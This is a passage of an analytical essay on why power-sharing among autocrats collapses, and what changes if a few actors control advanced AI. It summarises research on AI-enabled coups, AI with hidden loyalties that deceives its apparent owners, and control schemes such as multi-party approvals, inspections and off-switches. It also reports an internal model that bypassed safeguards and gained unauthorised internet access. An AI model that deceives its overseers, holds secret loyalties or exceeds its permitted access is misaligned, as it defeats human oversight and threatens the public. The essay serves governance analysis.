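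Mexico had more than fifty presidents in the first four decades after independence in 1821. In 1929, when no general was strong enough to seize power easily, Plutarco Calles persuaded the main political factions to join a single party. About a quarter of the army rebelled and lost. From the 1930s the party chose a new president every six years. Presidents were much more powerful than their ministers, had great power over appointments and could usually pick their successors. But none held office long enough to build a permanent following, so Mexico avoided lasting one-person rule.

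Boix and Svolik also looked for this pattern in data on dictatorships from 1950 to 1999. Leaders with a legislature lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 for those without one. After adjusting for economic conditions and other differences, they estimated that having a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it would otherwise be. This may overstate the benefit, because secure rulers can more safely allow a legislature, and men who take power by force tend to close the existing one. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) finds limited evidence that legislatures stabilise dictatorships, partly because of gaps in the data.

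Having a legislature is also a poor sign that a regime's leaders share power. Meng and colleagues found that 78 per cent of authoritarian regimes had one during the Cold War and 92 per cent afterwards. But the average personalism score rose more or less steadily from 1950 to 2010.

### What helps a leader escape control

In Geddes and colleagues' account, much depends on whether the group that seized power is united. A united group can bargain with the leader together and threaten to replace him, but if the group is divided, he can bargain with each faction separately. If he needs the support of any three factions out of five, for example, each faction knows that he can govern without it, so it accepts less than the five could have demanded together.

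Divisions within an army also weaken the generals' position. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a dictator who consults them and to remove one who doesn't. Generals whose junior officers may disobey can't prevent a coup from below, so their promises are worth little and a dictator gains less by consulting them. Chile and Argentina don't fit this explanation well, because the more disciplined Chilean army produced the general who stayed in power. Discipline can help officers restrain a leader, but it also helps a leader who controls promotions.

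A failed coup can also help a leader concentrate power, partly because the threat of another is less credible for a while. Joseph Momoh of Sierra Leone, for example, took personal control of the security forces in 1987 after uncovering a plot. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, who have studied failed coups with John Chin, consider them an important cause of personalisation. It is hard to say how much of the later increase in personalisation the failed coup causes, because officers are most likely to rebel against a leader who is already taking power from them and might have continued anyway.

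Oil revenue lets a ruler pay supporters without sharing power with the people who produce most of the country's wealth. Matthew Fails found in 2019 that increases in oil income raise personalism scores. Boix and Svolik, however, found no significant link between oil exports and whether a dictatorship had a legislature. They did find a link between having a legislature and depending on a few exports of any kind. In a typical dictatorship without a legislature, the chance of creating one in a given year was about 1 in 8 if the economy was highly diversified and 1 in 28 if it exported a single product.

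The results on oil may not conflict, because they concern different outcomes. A ruler can use oil money to win control of the army while leaving a weak legislature in place. In addition, Boix and Svolik recorded only whether oil made up at least a third of exports, so they would miss the effect of a price rise in a country that already depended on oil.

Foreign backing could similarly make a ruler less dependent on allies at home. Adam Casey found that Soviet sponsorship made it easier for client governments to protect themselves against coups, and Andrew Boutton found that leaders with defence alliances were more likely to purge their elites. Boix and Svolik estimate that the end of the Cold War roughly doubled the yearly chance that a dictatorship dependent on a single export would create a legislature, from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent. They attribute this to declining superpower support, but many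 other things changed around 1990.

Average personalisation scores rose when foreign support declined, whereas they should have fallen if that support were the main cause of personalisation. Foreign support may still have mattered a great deal to particular rulers, such as those who relied on Soviet help against their own officers.

### Whether a small coalition is safer for the ruler

In a model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others, a ruler and a challenger compete for supporters by offering private rewards and public goods. The fewer supporters a ruler needs, the more he can give each of them privately, so a narrow coalition is easier to win over. Meng and colleagues class the private rewards as pure spoils transfers because the ruler can replace his supporters in the next round, however well he rewarded them in the last.

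Boix and Svolik, looking at the ruler's allies, similarly conclude that a ruler with a larger coalition is easier to remove. Suppose a government needs 60 per cent of the power in a country. A ruler who has 10 per cent needs allies with another 50, and a challenger who has the remaining 40 can replace him by winning over two-fifths of those allies. If the ruler has 30 per cent, he needs allies with only 30, and the same challenger must win over two-thirds of them.

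This calculation leaves out free riding, the temptation to let somebody else take the risk of rebelling. The temptation grows as the coalition gets larger, because each member's participation matters less. It does not arise in Boix and Svolik's model because allies who stay loyal to a ruler get nothing if a rebellion succeeds. In practice, bystanders often keep their jobs. Most Soviet officials kept theirs after Khrushchev fell, so they could benefit from the plot without taking part.

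Members also have to agree on when to act and who should take over. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire 2024) argues that conflicting interests can leave elites unable to check a dictator even where he shares power widely. This seems a better explanation than the group's size alone. Four commanders who each want the presidency may restrain a ruler less than forty officials who agree on a successor. The personalism index can't show which explanation is right, because none of its eight questions covers how many people the ruler depends on or whether they trust one another.

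### What the count means for Tullock

A direct test of Tullock's claim would start with groups of near-equals and count the remaining members of each group every year. The available data follow leaders instead. If a leader expels one of his four partners and replaces him with a friend, the index may rise, but the data don't show that a partner has gone. If the partners remove the leader, the data start a new record for his successor, even though most of the group is still in place.

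Many of the 466 leaders never belonged to a group of equals. Some were kings, and others inherited a party that already had a clear leader. Geddes and colleagues observe that officers who seize power together usually give the top post to whoever outranks the rest. These officers, too, may therefore be unequal from the start. The rate of collapse among true equals could be higher or lower than the rate among all 466 leaders.

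The coders also worked largely from hindsight, and dictatorships conceal how they make decisions. A researcher who knows that a leader lasted thirty years may be quicker to interpret his early appointments as a grab for power. Some dates are debatable even in famous cases. The data show Mao taking personal control of the armed forces in 1964, when he changed China's military strategy, but he had led the party's forces since well before 1949.

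Four in five leaders took at least one of the eight steps. With these reservations, the evidence supports the weaker claim that one member of a ruling group usually tries to gain power over the others. It gives little support to the idea that groups nearly always shrink to one man, since most leaders took few of the steps and half were out of office within about five years. Tullock could reply that many of them fell to the kind of plot he described, but those plots shrank the group only where nobody replaced the people they removed.

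The few leaders who escape control also stay in office much longer, which makes them look more typical than they are. Suppose nine leaders in a row each last three years and a tenth rules alone for 27. In a randomly chosen year, there would be an even chance that the country was under one-person rule, although only one leader in ten had achieved it.

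## What changes when a few actors control advanced AI

Every leader in the data on dictatorships since 1946 depended on people who could refuse him. Soldiers could stay in their barracks, officials could ignore orders and party delegates could vote the other way. Artificial intelligence may one day do much of these people's work. A few people could then rule together with far fewer supporters than Octavian or Khrushchev needed, which might make them either less or more dangerous to one another.

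Suppose a few company heads, officials or states together control AI systems that nobody outside the group can match or resist. They would form a ruling coalition whether they shared command of one system or each owned one. No such group exists, so claims about how its members would treat one another are inferences from theory and history.

### Joint arrangements in late 2026

The nearest thing to a pact among AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Trump and six firms signed it on 29 September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that they fix problems (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight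 gap*). The one-page accord creates no enforceable federal requirements. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says such promises can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already cooperating on safety by mid-September, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold talks, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to share methods of testing models and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

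After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He added that this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement.

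Voluntary accords like these are similar promises made by rivals, not joint rule. Meng and her co-authors test for power sharing by asking what the others would suffer for cutting a member out, but these companies share no power from which a member could be cut out. Anthropic cannot veto a training run at OpenAI or dismiss its chief executive, and neither company controls the other's systems. Both also answer to boards, courts and governments.

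Each company has also slowed down on its own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on that model's successors. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but neither company bound the other. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, had warned in July that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow the whole field do not exist.

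Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make restraint compulsory. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports no new laws eleven weeks after his first public call for oversight. Still, the US government could enforce a bargain among American companies. Washington and Beijing have no higher authority to enforce one between them, just as Caesar and Pompey had none.

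### How AI could replace supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a leader might seize power without persuading anyone to help him. It considers AI far more capable than any that existed when it was written, AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

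Forethought's first concern is AI that is openly loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state presses for robots that obey him, and the developers train them to obey both him and the law without specifying which comes first. Even well-meaning designers can find it hard to decide what the law requires. In June 1957, for example, Marshal Zhukov had to choose between the Presidium's majority and the party's written rules. An automated army would follow its designers' instructions for such disputes, if they had anticipated them.

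The second concern is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its owner but serves someone else. Forethought thinks executives of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the research and few employees see the work. In 2025, Forethought considered the known examples of deceptive AI basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve too, but an auditor whose AI is weaker than the company's may still miss a great deal.

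Third, a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. Forethought expects rising costs, faster progress and perhaps government takeovers to reduce the number of leading projects. Senior people in each project could restrict access, citing security. They would also need fewer employees. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system.

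These arguments rest on scenarios, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. But Forethought also draws on the history of ordinary coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Military machines might therefore become dangerous before a leader had automated a whole army.

Forethought's analysis is mostly about a person or small group taking power from legislatures, courts and voters. Its sections on winning elections and abusing emergency powers matter less once a group already rules. But its central argument also applies to partners in a ruling group, because a ruler's supporters limit what he can do to his colleagues. Forethought says a successful coup leader could go on to replace even his closest allies with AI.

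A partner may also lose his place because AI does what his followers used to do. Suppose three rulers have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the power of the ruler with 4 comes entirely from soldiers. If machines make his soldiers useless, he brings nothing to the coalition. That leaves the other two, and the stronger of them can take over, even though neither planned to get rid of the third.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems are most dangerous among partners when one partner supplies the others. If a company head builds the systems that a president and a general rely on, those two can't be sure they have any power of their own, because the systems may secretly be loyal to the company head. Exclusive access to advanced AI may put all three far ahead of the public, but their safety from one another depends on how much their access differs.

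### Which assumptions still hold

The models of ruling groups assume that each member can use his power as he wants. Machines that obeyed only their owner could not desert him as Lepidus's legions did. Such obedience might raise α in Polborn and Polborn's formula, making the stronger side more likely to win. Three partners would still not be safe, since the second-strongest could attack the strongest and force the weakest to choose a side.

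Unreliable soldiers have also prevented wars between rulers. Antony and Octavian made peace at Brundisium partly because their armies did not want to fight. The more important effect of reliable machines seems to be that they would remove this restraint, leaving only fear of one another to keep the partners from war.

But a ruler may not be able to count on machines either. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that later take power for themselves. Machines with a hidden loyalty could also all change sides at once, whereas Lepidus's legions left him over a day and a night.

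In the models, partners can also add their power together, so Three and Four count as 7 against Five. This is reasonable for armies but may not be for AI. If Five's systems can break into anything his partners own, two weaker systems may protect them no better than one. Five would then already be beyond their control, despite their higher total. But if Three and Four can pool their computer chips and research, they may be worth more than 7. Nobody knows which is more realistic, and the answer could change with each generation of AI.

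In Svolik's model, a leader gains power in small steps that his allies see imperfectly. AI could make those steps harder to see. Forethought notes that building a military force has always been slow and visible, whereas companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. In April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what those internal models could do. Improving software requires no new barracks or suspicious promotions, so a leader's partners might learn of an improvement only when somebody uses it.

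But some parts of AI are easier to observe than political power has been. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity, and computers can record every instruction they receive. A Roman general could not have measured how many of his men would march on the capital. If partners could inspect the right records, they might know more about one another's strength than any previous group of rulers did, which would reduce the mistaken confidence that can break up a group of near-equals.

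The models also depend on members caring about the future, and even a patient member may act like an impatient one if he expects the contest to end soon. Suppose that Three values next year's spoils at 90 per cent of this year's. He would normally refuse to plot with Four, but he also fears that a colleague may gain a permanent lead first and shut him out. If he thinks the existing partnership has less than about a 46 per cent chance of surviving each year, he should join the plot, even though Four will expel him after they have ruled together for a year.

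A decisive lead in AI also removes the leader's own reasons for restraint. A partner who can defeat the other two doesn't need help to expel them, and if his lead is permanent, he needn't worry about what they will do later.

In the models, the death of one of three partners leaves an unstable pair. AI may make such a death matter less, because it could keep guarding the dead man's share of power under instructions he had left, or pass it at once to an heir he had named. Forethought suggests that rulers could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. But this would help only if the survivors believed the instructions would work. If the systems were loyal only to the dead man, they could also be left with no one to obey, and his partners would then have a strong reason to race for control of them.

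### When one partner doubles his power

Suppose the three rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 agree to share power, but the strongest secretly doubles his. He now has 10, and the other two have 7 between them. In the original model, he expels them both. They still have good reasons to refuse to plot with him, but he no longer needs their help.

Only Five can outweigh his two partners combined by doubling his power once. Three would have 6 against 9, and Four would have 8 against 8. Five needs to gain only a little more than 40 per cent to pass his partners' combined 7, which would take about two months if his power doubles every four.

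Five's partners might survive by luck, but he has more reason to attack because they don't know his power has doubled. At α = 2, the doubling raises his chance of beating Three and Four together from 34 per cent to 67 per cent. In peace he gets only 42 per cent of the spoils, because his partners still think he has a power of 5. If he revealed his true power, they might give him 59 per cent, but he would still do better by fighting.

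Discovering the secret early might not save the partnership. Suppose Three and Four notice when Five has reached 6. They can still defeat him by 7 to 6, but Four would then be able to expel Three. If Three waits, Five expels him instead. Three gets 43 per cent of the spoils while he rules with Four, compared with 23 per cent while he waits for Five, so he probably joins Four against Five. Shared rule collapses either way, but Four ends up in command instead of Five if the partners notice in time. To be safe, Three needs both a warning about Five and a way to stop Four from expelling him.

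Five might also overtake the others without secrecy, just by starting first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth is super-exponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. In the table, the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. Five starts immediately and his partners start three months later. All the numbers are invented.

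| Months since Five started | Five's power | Three's and Four's combined power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 10 | 11.8 |
| 18 | 20 | 19.8 |
| 21 | 40 | 28 |

If every doubling took twelve months, Five would stay at about 85 per cent of his partners' combined power and never overtake them. If each doubling took less time than the last, the same three-month lead would let him overtake them after a year and a half. His partners might watch him the whole time and see nothing alarming, since he would still be behind at the end of the first year.

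### Orders that need several approvals

AI might also give rulers ways to bind themselves that earlier rulers lacked. For example, partners could share a system that acts only when several of them approve. Forethought suggests a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons. Several people would have to approve an order to a large group of weapons, more would have to approve a major change of objective, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, junior officers could each command a few weapons, so that a general could use a large force only through them.

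Chile's junta required unanimity to pass a law, but that rule worked only because the commanders and their men respected it. An AI system could enforce such a rule by rejecting orders from any commander acting alone.

A rule that requires two approvals to use an AI system, meant to stop any one partner from seizing power, can make it easier for two partners to expel the third. Suppose the three partners (Three, Four and Five) jointly own one system and nothing else, and any two can direct it. Three and Four can then use it against Five. Three would normally fear being next, but if the system still needs two approvals after Five has gone, Four can't use it without Three's consent. Three is therefore safe and no longer has a reason to protect Five.

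Requiring all three partners to approve would prevent this, but then each could block the others. If one died, the system might be permanently disabled unless they had agreed who would inherit the vote. The rule would also have to cover every decisive system, including any built later, or one partner could follow it while building something stronger elsewhere.

### Inspection and separate systems

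Partners could also let inspectors into one another's projects. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei has proposed something like this for companies, where independent experts would have the same access as employees. Forethought wants auditors to have deep access to models, including those a company uses only internally, and wants projects to disclose how they use their computing power.

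Inspections would have to be frequent. If Five can overtake his partners in two months, inspecting every three months is too slow, and even monthly inspections leave Three and Four only a few weeks to agree on a response and carry it out. Inspectors would also need to understand what they saw. Forethought argues that when one project is far ahead, nobody outside it may know enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and that the project's own checks would be unreliable. Inspection is therefore likely to work best while the partners are nearly equal and to fail as one pulls ahead.

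Partners might also refuse inspection for legitimate reasons. An inspector could learn enough to copy a rival's methods, and a state might worry about revealing weaknesses in its defences. Both problems would be easier to manage if inspectors could confirm a few agreed facts, such as how much computing power a project had used, without seeing the rest. These facts might not be enough, because better software can make a project's AI more capable without more chips.

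If each partner had a separate system, he could use it to watch the others. Forethought notes that several projects of similar ability could monitor one another in important settings, which would reduce the harm from any one project's hidden loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy from several providers. The providers would have to be fully independent, since a single project whose AI designed all their products might still control everything.

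The partners would also have to keep pace with one another, like the close rivals in Papazyan's model. With AI, a partner who falls behind even briefly may never catch up. If each partner has a separate AI system, each also has a weapon that can protect its share of power or be used to seize the others' shares. Meng and her co-authors describe this kind of double-edged sword, and Roman armies posed the same problem.

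Forethought also recommends an off-switch for autonomous weapons that works independently of the AI inside them. Each partner might hold one for the others' weapons, which would be less dangerous than commanding those weapons because a switch can only stop a weapon, not aim it. But a partner who switched off the others' weapons first might have the only ones still working. The switches would be safer if using one disabled every partner's weapons at once, including the user's own.

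### An AI enforcer

The rulers in Boix and Svolik's account have nobody to enforce their bargains. AI could, in principle, provide an enforcer with no ambitions of its own. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution run by AI could pursue its founders' goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

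An enforcer of a bargain among Three, Four and Five would have to be stronger than any one of them. Its hardest task would be to protect Three from Four and Five, whose combined power is 9. Even with Three fighting on its side, the enforcer would need a power of more than 6. If Five doubled his power to 10, it would need more than 11 for the same task. The enforcer would therefore have to gain power as the partners did, or stop them from gaining it.

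The partners would need to trust the AI enforcer to follow its instructions and to have no hidden loyalty to any of them. Each would probably want his own experts to examine it, which again requires the partners to be roughly equal in ability when they set it up. According to Ya Libnan, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding. If so, the partners could not safely build an enforcer much more capable than themselves, although they might need one to deal with their other AI systems.

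Writing the instructions would also be difficult. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* argues that the prospect of radical change from AI is a reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes them harder to write because nobody knows what the change will involve. For instance, three rulers might agree to equal shares of computing power and later find that something else decides who is strongest.

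The three partners could allow amendments to their agreement, but Gafni's work on voting rules shows how easily members can vote away one another's rights. If two partners could amend the agreement, they could use the enforcer to expel the third. If nobody could amend it, they would be unable to correct their mistakes, perhaps for a very long time. Requiring all three to agree to any change would prevent two from expelling the third, but mistakes would still be hard to correct because one partner will usually benefit from a mistake and can block the change.

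A reliable enforcer might therefore keep shared rule from collapsing into one-person rule, but it could also make the three rulers impossible for anyone else to remove. Forethought's proposals are meant to prevent this too, by giving legislatures, courts, auditors and ordinary employees a share in overseeing AI alongside the people at the top.

Partners are most likely to agree to any of these arrangements before they know who will be ahead. Forethought argues that leaders in general all have an interest in preventing a seizure of power while none of them knows who will be able to carry one out. Once Five knows that he will soon pass 7, he has much less to gain from being bound. Pompey and Crassus disbanded their armies together in 70 BC, when neither had the upper hand.

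### Whether anyone would have a decisive lead

If rivals can copy each AI advance within months, a few people may never control the technology long enough to rule through it. There is some evidence that AI spreads quickly. Ya Libnan quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, on the small custom models "proliferating in the enterprise".

But the best models aren't necessarily spreading along with the small ones. According to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on one demanding science test as of April 2025. Axios reported in late 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. If companies hold back such models, the gap between what a few people can use and what everyone else can use may widen even as publicly available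 models improve.

The outcome depends on whether others catch up before the leader uses his advantage. A six-month delay in catching up might be harmless if a decisive lead takes years to build, but not if it takes weeks. If AI capabilities spread faster, outsiders would also be more likely to replace the partners, as Kérékou did when he overthrew Dahomey's Presidential Council. An outside threat might also hold the partners together for a time, as the threat from Brutus and Cassius did for the triumvirs.

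Even if a small group gained a decisive lead in AI, its rule would not necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about concentrated power in general. It argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail, and adds that wide access is not automatically safe either. In a group of three, the main means of correction is for two members to restrain the third. This fails if the third grows more powerful than the other two, but it might survive if they can see his progress, act in time and trust each other afterwards.

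Historical precedents are also a weaker guide to AI-based power than the formal models are. All the rulers in the historical cases relied on human supporters, from Roman legionaries to Soviet officials, so none of those cases can show what happens without them. The commitment problem applies more generally, because a partner can break a promise whether his power comes from soldiers or machines. But we can't use these cases to estimate how likely partners who control AI are to turn on one another, and any percentage forecast would have no data behind it.
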